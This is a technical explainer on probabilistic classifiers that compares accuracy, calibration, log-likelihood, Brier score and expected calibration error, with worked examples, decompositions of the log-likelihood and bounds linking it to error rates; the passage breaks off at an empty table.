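# Log-likelihood as a measure of calibration and accuracy, and why expected calibration error is hard to optimise

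## Accuracy, calibration and log-likelihood: what each one measures

A probabilistic classifier is a model that takes an input, such as a photograph or an email, and gives a probability to every label on a fixed list. Image-recognition networks are examples, and so are language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a fixed vocabulary. Researchers judge such models mainly by three quantities. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the most probable label is the true one. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, of the predictions to which a calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. The log-likelihood is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, and training a neural network classifier usually means maximising it.

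A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A network that names the right class 95% of the time but gives every answer a probability of 99.9% is accurate but overconfident. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

### Scoring the probabilities

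For an input and $K$ possible classes, a neural network first computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, and that probability (0.67 here) is the model's confidence.

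Over $n$ test cases with true labels $y_i$ and predicted classes $\hat{y}_i$, accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The probabilities enter only through which of them is largest, so a correct answer at confidence 0.51 counts exactly as much as a correct answer at 0.99.

The log-likelihood uses the probability itself. Most papers report it with the sign changed, as the negative log-likelihood (NLL), so that lower is better:

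$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i(y_i)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true label of case $i$. I. J. Good proposed this logarithmic score in 1952, and machine-learning papers also call it log loss or cross-entropy. It is zero if the model gives probability 1 to every true label. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if the model gives probability zero to even one true label. Papers scale it differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines the NLL as a sum over cases, while *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) divides the multi-class version by both the number of cases and the number of classes.

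The NLL for a single case does not depend on how the model spread the remaining probability over the wrong classes, but the average over many cases does. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give an example in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*. If the true class is the first of three, the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) both score $-\ln 0.8$. But suppose that, over many such cases, the first class occurs 80% of the time and the second 20%. The expected NLL is then $-(0.8 \ln p_1 + 0.2 \ln p_2)$, which is 0.50 for the first forecast and 0.64 for the second, and no forecast does better than the first. The NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

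Researchers usually report a language model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its NLL per token. An NLL of 2.08 per token corresponds to a perplexity of 8, the same as a model would get if at every step it spread its probability evenly over eight tokens that included the correct one.

The other strictly proper rule in wide use is older. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was writing for the US Weather Bureau about a practical nuisance: forecasters could improve their marks by "playing the system" instead of stating what they believed. His remedy was the squared error between the forecast probabilities and the outcome,

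$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

where $y_{ik}$ is 1 if case $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. The score runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for certainty in the wrong outcome every time. (Many later authors halve it.) Brier's own illustration was a set of ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42.

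### Calibration and its binned estimate

When there are more than two classes, "calibrated" has at least three meanings, which Silva Filho and colleagues distinguish. A model is top-label calibrated if its predicted class is correct in a fraction $p$ of the cases where it has confidence $p$ in that class. It is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $k$, a fraction $p$ of the cases where it gives class $k$ probability $p$ belong to that class. It is fully calibrated if, among cases that receive the same list of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions.

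Full calibration implies the other two. Class-wise calibration does not imply top-label calibration. The survey gives a 40-case counterexample in which every class is calibrated, but only 35% of the twenty predictions made at confidence 0.4 are correct. Top-label calibration is the most common of the three in practice, and Lane points out that it is the only one an outsider can check when a classifier reports only its top probability.

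All three are properties of groups of predictions. If a model makes ten predictions at confidence 0.7 and seven are right, it is perfectly calibrated on those ten, though no single one of them "was" 70% right. The natural measure of failure is the true calibration error, the average gap over the whole population between the confidence $C$ and the frequency of being right at that confidence:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C) - C|\,\big]$$

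Nobody can compute this directly for a neural network. Its confidences vary continuously, so hardly any two test cases share the same one, and a frequency needs more than one case. The standard way round the difficulty is to pool cases whose confidences are close. One sorts the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in the bin:

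$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

This is the expected calibration error. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) for two-class problems, using ten bins and the probability of the positive class instead of the confidence. Later papers usually cite *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), by the same three researchers. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues observe in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that the original definition didn't specify where to put the bin edges or how to handle more than two classes. Most of the field adopted the choices of Guo and colleagues, who used bins of equal width and looked only at the predicted class. Their experiments used 15 bins.

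The value depends on the version used. On a toy set of 30 three-class predictions sorted into five bins, Silva Filho and colleagues obtain 0.21 from the top-label formula and 0.18 from the class-wise one. Terminology also varies. Silva Filho and colleagues prefer "estimated calibration error" because the quantity comes from a finite sample, whereas *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, uses "expected calibration error" for the population quantity, which involves no bins. Below, ECE always means the binned estimate.

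### Ten predictions by hand

Suppose a classifier sorts ten photographs into cats and dogs. With two classes, the confidence is never below 0.5, and when a prediction is wrong, the classifier gave the true label a probability of one minus the confidence. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into five bins of equal width, only the top three contain any predictions.

| Bin | Confidence | Correct? | Probability of true label | $-\ln$ of that probability |
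|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.52 | no | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.58 | yes | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.65 | yes | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | no | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.70 | yes | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.75 | yes | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.90 | yes | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95 | no | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.95 | yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |

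Seven of the ten are right, so accuracy is 0.70. The lowest bin holds two predictions, with accuracy 0.50 and mean confidence 0.55. The middle bin holds four, with accuracy 0.75 and mean confidence 0.70, so there the classifier is slightly underconfident. The top bin also holds four, with accuracy 0.75 against a mean confidence of 0.925. Hence

$$\text{ECE} = 0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.175 = 0.10$$

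and most of it comes from the top bin. The last column of the table sums to 6.82, which gives an NLL of 0.68. That is a poor result. A classifier that gave every photograph 50–50 would score $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and this one does hardly better despite being right seven times in ten. The photograph it got wrong at confidence 0.95 contributes 44% of the total. The Brier score is 0.43, against 0.50 for the 50–50 classifier.

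If the confidence of that bad mistake rises from 0.95 to 0.999, accuracy stays at 0.70 and the ECE barely moves, from 0.100 to 0.105. The Brier score goes from 0.43 to 0.45. The NLL rises from 0.68 to 1.07, well above the 50–50 classifier's, because the true label for that example now has a probability of one in a thousand.

### Temperature scaling

Many trained networks are overconfident, and the usual repair is temperature scaling. One divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

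$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities towards $1/K$ each, and one below 1 sharpens them. At $T = 2$ the logits 2, 1 and 0 give 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes stays the same, so the accuracy does not change. One chooses $T$ by minimising the NLL on labelled data held out from training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this is easy because the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, with a single minimum provided that the held-out set contains at least one misclassified case. If it contains none, which is a real risk when the set is small, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ shrinks towards zero, and the procedure pushes every confidence towards 1.

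Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling popular by showing how much a single parameter could reduce ECE. For a 110-layer image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. They knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration, but Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether two-class forecasts were calibrated. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) still teaches ECE as the measure of calibration and temperature scaling as the way to improve it.

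On the ten photographs, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidences of 0.95 to 0.81 and those of 0.90 to 0.75. The NLL improves from 0.68 to 0.62, but the ECE, with the same bin edges, worsens from 0.10 to 0.17. This happens because the predictions in the middle of the range were not overconfident and several of them have moved into other bins. Ten cases are far too few to tell whether the new probabilities are better calibrated, but they show that the NLL can improve while the ECE worsens on the same data. When Nixon and colleagues varied the temperature of a trained network, they also found that the value that minimised the calibration error differed from the value that minimised the NLL.

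### Two claims to test

Researchers often claim that the log-likelihood measures both calibration and accuracy. Some count this in its favour. Lane lists it as a drawback, writing that the NLL "conflates accuracy and calibration", and Nixon and colleagues wanted a number that reflects calibration alone. The word "accuracy" needs care here, because in the example above the NLL rose by more than half while the share of correct predictions did not change.

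Nixon and colleagues tuned temperatures directly on the ECE and its variants without trouble, which is evidence against the other claim, that nobody can sensibly optimise the ECE directly. However, they were adjusting one parameter of a finished network whose predicted classes could not change. It is much harder to say what happens when the ECE guides the training of the network itself. Silva Filho and colleagues note one problem with optimising the ECE directly, which is that a model can minimise it by predicting the overall class proportions for every input.

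## How the log-likelihood splits into calibration and refinement

The expected NLL is the sum of the loss from misstated probabilities and the loss that remains because the model's outputs do not fully separate the classes. This split follows in a few lines from the proof that the NLL is strictly proper.

### Why the true probabilities score best

Take a single input whose true class probabilities are $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, and a forecast $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$. Class $k$ occurs with probability $q_k$ and then costs $-\ln p_k$, so the expected NLL is

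$$-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k = \underbrace{-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_k q_k \ln \frac{q_k}{p_k}}_{\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the truth. It is zero when one class is certain and $\ln K$ when all classes are equally likely, and the forecast does not appear in it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the truth to the forecast. To see that it is never negative, recall that $\ln x \le x - 1$ for every positive $x$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the classes that can occur gives

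$$-\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k} \le \sum_k q_k \left(\frac{p_k}{q_k} - 1\right) = \sum_k p_k - 1 \le 0$$

and equality requires $p_k = q_k$ for every class. The expected NLL therefore reaches its minimum, $H(q)$, at the true probabilities and nowhere else. In the earlier three-class example, the forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) had an expected NLL 0.14 higher than the true probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0), and that 0.14 is the KL divergence.

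In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show that every proper scoring rule has its own entropy and divergence. The entropy is the score that an honest forecaster expects, and the divergence is how much the expected score worsens if the forecaster reports something else. For the Brier score, the entropy is $\sum_k q_k(1 - q_k)$ and the divergence is the squared distance $\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$.

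Some natural-looking scores fail the test. One is the absolute error, $|Y - p|$, which appears as an exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching notes from 2026. If the chance of rain is 90%, a forecaster who says 0.9 has an expected absolute error of 0.18, while one who says 1 has an expected error of 0.10, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating.

### Grouping the inputs by the model's output

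Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities a model gives for input $X$, and let $C = P(Y \mid f(X))$ be the class frequencies among all inputs that receive the same list. If it rains on 60% of the days for which a model gives rain a probability of 0.7, then $f(X)$ is (0.7, 0.3) on those days and $C$ is (0.6, 0.4).

Within such a group the labels occur with frequencies $C$, and every input gets the same forecast. The identity above therefore applies with $C$ in the place of the truth, and the average NLL of the group is $H(C) + \text{KL}(C \,\|\, f)$. Averaging over all the groups gives

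$$\mathbb{E}[\text{NLL}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The calibration term is zero only if the model is fully calibrated, meaning that the whole list of probabilities matches the class frequencies. It also equals the amount the NLL would fall if we replaced every output with the matching $C$, which is the best possible recalibration. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on this second interpretation to estimate calibration error from data, which a later section covers.

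The refinement term is what would remain after that replacement. No recalibration can lower it, because a function of the model's output cannot separate two inputs that share an output. Temperature scaling also never merges two different outputs, so it leaves the refinement term unchanged and affects the expected NLL only through the calibration term.

Meteorologists found the split first, for the Brier score. Silva Filho and colleagues credit Sanders (1963), while Kull and Flach's *Novel Decompositions of Proper Scoring Rules for Classification* (2015) credits Allan Murphy (1972). In 1983, DeGroot and Fienberg extended it to every proper score for two-class problems. The derivation above is essentially the one in Bröcker's *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), which covers any finite number of classes and needs only a strictly proper score. Bröcker notes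 that atmospheric scientists hardly knew DeGroot and Fienberg's result, and that he found it only while preparing his manuscript.

The names are a trap for anyone who reads the older papers. "Reliability" usually means calibration, but "resolution" has meant both the refinement term and a different quantity, which Murphy introduced in 1973 when he divided the refinement term in two. If $\pi$ stands for the overall class proportions, then

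$$\mathbb{E}[H(C)] = H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(C \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

and the subtracted part is Murphy's resolution, in the form it takes for the NLL. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, point out that for the NLL it equals the mutual information between the model's output and the label, a standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Since $H(\pi)$ is the same for every model on a given task, a model's expected log-likelihood depends on how much its outputs reveal about the label, less a deduction for misstated probabilities.

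### Four forecasters

Suppose half of all days in a town start with low air pressure, and it rains on 90% of those days and 10% of the others. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses two groups with these probabilities to show that a constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The table adds three forecasters who look at the barometer. Its first column gives their probabilities of rain on low-pressure days and on other days.

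| Forecasts | Accuracy | True calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 90% | 0.09 | 0.144 | 0.325 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 90% | 0.30 | 0.226 | 0.325 | 0.551 |

(The terms in the third row add up to 0.470 before rounding.)

The constant forecaster puts all the days in one group. It rains on half of them, so $C$ is 0.5, the calibration term is zero and the refinement term is $\ln 2$. The other three forecasters each give one probability for one kind of day and a different probability for the other, which makes two groups. It rains on 90% of the days in one group and 10% in the other, whatever those probabilities are, so all three have the same refinement term, $-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.325$. They differ only in the calibration term,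 which for the overconfident forecaster is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.01)$, or 0.144.

A temperature of 2.09 turns 0.99/0.01 into 0.9/0.1, and a temperature of 0.18 does the same for 0.6/0.4. Either forecaster can therefore reach an NLL of 0.325 by adjusting only the temperature. Changing the temperature doesn't help the constant forecaster because its two logits are equal.

The constant forecaster ties with the best forecaster on true calibration error and beats the other two, but it has the worst NLL of the four. Even the underconfident 0.6/0.4 forecasts, with a calibration error of 0.30, have a lower NLL than the constant forecaster, because the information they carry about the label (0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368) exceeds the loss from misstated probabilities (0.226).

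### Information that the output discards

Some of the refinement term comes from chance, which no model can remove. If rain on low-pressure days is a matter of chance, a forecaster with only a barometer cannot do better than 0.325. The rest of the term comes from inputs to which the model gives the same prediction although their true probabilities differ.

To separate the two parts, let $Q = P(Y \mid X)$ be the true class probabilities given everything in the input. Take all the inputs that share one output, and imagine forecasting $C$ for each of them. The average NLL in this group is $H(C)$, because the labels occur with frequencies $C$. But one can also apply the first identity to each input separately, with $Q$ as the truth and $C$ as the forecast, which gives $H(Q) + \text{KL}(Q \,\|\, C)$. The averages must agree, so

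$$\mathbb{E}[H(C)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, C)\big]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(Q)\big]}_{\text{irreducible noise}}$$

Kull and Flach proved that this three-way split of the total holds for every strictly proper score, and they named the middle part the grouping loss. For the constant forecaster, the refinement term of 0.693 is the sum of a grouping loss of 0.368 and noise of 0.325. The three forecasters who use the barometer have no grouping loss.

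In Kull and Flach's own example, none of the three parts is zero. Their model gives the positive class a probability of 0.9 for four cases and 0.3 for four others. Three of the first four and two of the second four are positive. The features make the positive class certain for two of the first four cases and give it a probability of 0.5 for the other two. The NLL is 0.717, of which 0.090 is miscalibration, 0.108 is grouping loss and 0.520 is noise. Raising the 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the miscalibration to 0.056 and leaves the grouping loss and noise unchanged.

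Grouping loss matters to anyone who acts on individual predictions. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people. 60% of them may have cancer, but the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has it and another in which 20% do. The stated risk is then wrong for every person in the group, even though the calibration error is zero.

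The grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes $Q$, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues bound it from below. They take cases where a model has similar confidence, divide them into regions by their features, and compare the label frequencies of the regions. If a set of predictions at confidence 0.7 splits into one region where 60% are correct and another where 80% are, the spread between the regions contributes to the lower bound. The estimate leaves out any variation within a region. The researchers found grouping loss in pretrained image and language networks, especially when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data.

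Pooling predictions into bins, as the ECE does, also affects the split. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that, for every proper scoring rule, the refinement term never rises as the grouping becomes finer, so merging outputs into bins can't lower it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that binning inflates the grouping loss in this way. They also show that it shrinks the calibration term, because overstated and understated probabilities in the same bin partly cancel.

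Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's contribution in 2026 was to derive all these splits from one rule about levels of information. Suppose that a forecast uses only the information in some level $A$, and that a richer level $B$ contains everything in $A$ and possibly more. If $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the true class probabilities given each level, the expected NLL of the forecast $T$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(Q_A \,\|\, T)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(Q_B \,\|\, Q_A)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(Q_B)\big]$$

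If level $A$ is the model's output and level $B$ is the full input, this is Kull and Flach's split. The middle term is then the mutual information between the label and the input given the output, which measures how much someone who has seen the output could still learn about the label from the input.

We can repeat the step with still more information. A forecaster who adds satellite images to the barometer might find that some low-pressure days are almost sure to be wet and others are not. Part of the 0.325 would then turn out to come from missing information. "Irreducible" noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that recalibration reduces the first term, a model that retains more of the input reduces the second, and only richer inputs or better data reduce the third. They also warn that averaging several calibrated models generally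 does not give a calibrated one, even when the average has a better overall score.

### Discriminating power and accuracy

The refinement term measures how well the model's outputs separate cases with different labels. People often call this discriminating power, and some call it accuracy, which can be confused with the share of correct predictions. Refinement and the share of correct predictions can rank models differently even when every model is perfectly calibrated.

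Suppose two medical tests are used for a condition that half the patients have. Test A gives every patient an answer with 87% confidence and is right 87% of the time. Test B gives half the patients an answer that is certain and always right, and tells the others only that their chance is 50%. Test A's accuracy is 87% and test B's is 75%, but the refinement term, where lower is better, is 0.386 for test A and 0.347 for test B, so test B has the higher log-likelihood. Compared with test A, test B gains more log-likelihood from its certain answers than it loses from its 50% answers.

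The Brier score ranks them the other way, at 0.226 for test A and 0.250 for test B. Bröcker proved that if one forecaster could reproduce another's forecasts from their own, adding random noise if necessary, then the first has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. He thought it plausible that the ranking would depend on the score when neither set of forecasts can be reproduced from the other, as with these two tests.

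Gneiting and Raftery list accuracy as a proper scoring rule, but not a strictly proper one. If the true probabilities are $q$ and a forecaster's most probable class is $\hat{y}$, the expected accuracy is $q_{\hat{y}}$. This is highest when $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest $q_k$, so a forecaster who reports $q$ gets the highest possible expected accuracy. But so does any other forecaster with the same most probable class. On a low-pressure day, forecasts of 0.51, 0.9 and 0.999 all have an expected accuracy of 90%, which is why the last three forecasters in the table have the same accuracy.

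The strictly proper scores have the opposite limitation, since they do not always rank a correct prediction above a wrong one. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) discusses a three-class case in which the forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) narrowly misses the true second class and gets a Brier score of 0.520, while the forecast (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) correctly predicts the first class and gets a worse score of 0.653. The NLL behaves in the same way, at 0.71 for the wrong forecast and 1.08 for the correct one. With $K$ classes, the NLL can be almost $\ln K$ for a correct prediction and barely more than $\ln 2$ for a wrong one, so correct predictions are guaranteed to score better only when there are two classes.

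Ahmadian calculates the smallest penalty on wrong predictions that restores the order, which is 0.423 for the Brier score with 13 classes. The penalised score stays strictly proper if a fixed rule breaks ties, but a larger penalty than necessary moves it closer to a plain count of errors. Whether the order needs restoring is debatable. The near miss gave the true class a probability of 0.49 and the lucky guess gave it 0.34, so the near miss was the better probability forecast.

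### The log and Brier penalties for confident errors

With two classes, a prediction that assigns probability $p$ to the true label receives a penalty of $-\ln p$ under the log score and $2(1-p)^2$ under the Brier score. At $p = 0.1$ the penalties are 2.30 and 1.62. At $p = 0.01$ they are 4.61 and 1.96, and at $p = 0.001$ they are 6.91 and 1.996. Each further tenfold decrease in $p$ adds 2.30 to the log penalty, while the Brier penalty is already close to its maximum of 2.

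The calibration terms differ in the same way. Popordanoska and colleagues note that the KL version has no upper limit and that the squared version cannot exceed 2. For the town with the barometer, the terms are as follows.

| Forecasts | True calibration error | Calibration term, NLL | Calibration term, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.300 | 0.226 | 0.180 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.144 | 0.016 |
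| 0.999 / 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.367 | 0.020 |
| 0.9999 / 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.596 | 0.020 |

The timid forecaster is by far the worst calibrated of the four according to the Brier score and the true calibration error, but the forecasters in the last two rows are worse calibrated according to the NLL. The measures rank the forecasters differently even though the true frequencies are known and no bins are used. The forecaster who says 0.999 and is right 90% of the time has a total NLL of 0.692, almost the same as the constant forecaster's 0.693.

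Which penalty is preferable depends on what people will do with the probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result of Schervish (1989) that makes this precise for two classes. Consider someone who takes a precaution whenever the forecast probability exceeds a threshold $t$. Suppose that an unnecessary precaution costs them $t$ and an unprotected event costs them $1 - t$, which makes $t$ the right threshold for anyone who knows the true probability. If the event happens after a forecast of $p$, everyone with a threshold above $p$ is caught unprotected. Adding up their losses, with a weight $w(t)$ for each threshold, gives

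$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\, w(t)\, dt$$

Setting $w(t) = 4$ for all thresholds gives the Brier score, $2(1-p)^2$, and setting $w(t) = 1/(t(1-t))$ gives the log score, $-\ln p$. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. This is useful when small probabilities matter, as in warnings of rare disasters, where 0.01 and 0.0001 call for different actions. It is a drawback if the test set contains mislabelled cases, because a few of them can dominate the average.

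Accuracy fits the same scheme, with all of the weight on the single threshold of 0.5.

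## Why more accurate classifiers tend to have higher log-likelihood

Across large collections of classifiers, accuracy and log-likelihood mostly rank models the same way, although they can rank two models differently, as they did for the two medical tests. The rankings mostly match partly because a low NLL sets a low upper bound on the error rate. The match also depends on how well calibrated the models are and how much they differ from one another.

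### What a low NLL guarantees

If a classifier gets a case wrong, the class it predicted had at least as much probability as the true one. The two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the true label had at most 0.5, and the case costs at least $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Correct predictions never cost less than zero. It follows that

$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

An NLL of 0.1 therefore guarantees an accuracy of at least 85.6%. The bound is exact only for a model that is certain whenever it is right and gives the true label a probability of 0.5 whenever it is wrong. Most models make far fewer errors than the bound allows. For example, the calibrated forecaster with the barometer has an NLL of 0.325, so the bound allows an error rate of up to 47%, but its actual error rate is 10%. The bound is useless once the NLL exceeds 0.693, because it then allows any error rate. Many networks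 have an NLL above this on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

High accuracy does not put an upper bound on NLL. A classifier with 99.9% accuracy has an infinite NLL if it gives probability zero to a single true label.

A second bound compares a model with the best possible one. For a given input, let $q$ be the true class probabilities and $p$ the forecast. Let $y^*$ be the class with the largest true probability and $\hat{y}$ the class the model predicts. Choosing $\hat{y}$ instead of $y^*$ raises the chance of an error by $q_{y^*} - q_{\hat{y}}$. Since the model gave $\hat{y}$ at least as much probability as $y^*$,

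$$q_{y^*} - q_{\hat{y}} \le (q_{y^*} - p_{y^*}) + (p_{\hat{y}} - q_{\hat{y}}) \le \sum_k |q_k - p_k|$$

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that the last sum is at most $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)}$. The KL divergence is the amount by which the expected NLL exceeds its minimum for that input. An average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so over all inputs

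$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess NLL}}$$

where both excesses are relative to a forecaster who knows the true probabilities given the input.

A model whose NLL approaches the lowest possible value must therefore approach the lowest possible error rate as well. The bound is almost exact when the two classes are nearly equally likely. If the true probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and a model predicts 50–50 and breaks the tie the wrong way, its excess NLL is 0.005 and its excess error is 10 percentage points, the most the bound allows. The bound is very loose when one class is much more likely. The 0.6/0.4 forecaster has an excess NLL of 0.226, so the bound allows 67 points of excess error, but the forecaster has none. To guarantee an error rate within one point of the best possible, the NLL would have to be within 0.00005 of its minimum, which is unknown for real datasets.

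### Limits for calibrated models

Both bounds hold for any model, but a fully calibrated model satisfies much tighter ones. Its accuracy equals its mean confidence, because predictions made with confidence $c$ are right a fraction $c$ of the time. Its expected NLL equals the mean entropy of its outputs, because the calibration term is zero. The same predictions therefore determine both its accuracy and its expected NLL.

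With two classes, a prediction with confidence $c$ has entropy $h(c) = -c \ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c)$. This falls from $\ln 2$ at $c = 0.5$ to zero at $c = 1$ along a curve that bulges above the straight line between those points. If $a$ is the accuracy, and so also the mean confidence, then

$$2 \ln 2\,(1 - a) \le \text{NLL} \le h(a)$$

| Accuracy | Lowest possible NLL | Highest possible NLL |
|---|---|---|
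| 75% | 0.347 | 0.562 |
| 80% | 0.277 | 0.500 |
| 87% | 0.180 | 0.386 |
| 95% | 0.069 | 0.199 |

A calibrated model has the highest NLL possible for its accuracy if all its predictions have the same confidence, and the lowest if each prediction has either 100% or 50% confidence. Test A, with 87% accuracy, is at its upper limit and test B, with 75%, is at its lower limit, which is why the less accurate test could have the lower NLL. A calibrated model with 95% accuracy always has a lower NLL than one with 80%, because their ranges do not overlap.

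With more classes the lower limit stays the same, but the upper limit rises to $h(a) + (1-a)\ln(K-1)$, since a model can spread probability over many wrong labels. For 80% accuracy and 1,000 classes, the range is from 0.277 to 1.882. A calibrated two-class model needs an accuracy of just over 92% to guarantee a lower NLL than one with 80%, and with 1,000 classes it needs almost 98%. So calibration alone does not guarantee that ImageNet classifiers rank the same by accuracy and NLL. If they do, it must be because real networks distribute their uncertainty in similar ways and their NLLs cover only a small part of the possible range.

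Most people who train a classifier by maximising the log-likelihood then judge it by accuracy, so they rely on this relationship. İrsoy (2019), in *On Expected Accuracy*, tested how much accuracy they lose by training this way. Raising the probability of a true label from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its log-likelihood by 0.69, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 adds only 0.20, although in a two-class problem only the second change corrects a prediction. İrsoy replaced the log-likelihood with the average probability of the true label, which counts the two improvements equally. This average is the accuracy a model would have if it drew its answers at random from its own probabilities, and a model maximises it by putting probability 1 on the most likely class.

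The new objective had very small gradients, and one run in ten on a digit-recognition task never recovered from an early plateau. Adding back a tenth of the log-likelihood fixed this. The mixture lowered the error rate of a small network on the digits from 1.49% to 1.40%. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the difference (92.39% accuracy against 92.20%) was not statistically significant. The advantage on the digits grew slightly when İrsoy randomised 5% of the labels, as one would expect, because the log-likelihood heavily penalises cases that look like confident mistakes. These gains are small, which suggests that the log-likelihood is a good stand-in for accuracy during training.

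### One confidence for every prediction

The limits above apply to calibrated models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, use a simple model to work out what miscalibration does to the comparison. They consider a two-class problem and a classifier that has the same confidence $c$ in every prediction. The true label has probability $c$ when the classifier is right and $1 - c$ when it is wrong, so at accuracy $a$ the NLL is

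$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

A classifier with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.80 scores 0.500. One with 85% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 scores 0.699, so the more accurate classifier loses. To find out how accurate it would have to be, we can set its NLL equal to the first one's and solve for the accuracy. For a rival with confidence $c'$, the critical accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{-\ln(1-c') - L}{\ln c' - \ln(1-c')}$$

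which is 89.3% at a confidence of 0.99. The table gives the accuracy that a rival needs in order to match the first classifier.

| Confidence of the rival | Critical accuracy |
|---|---|
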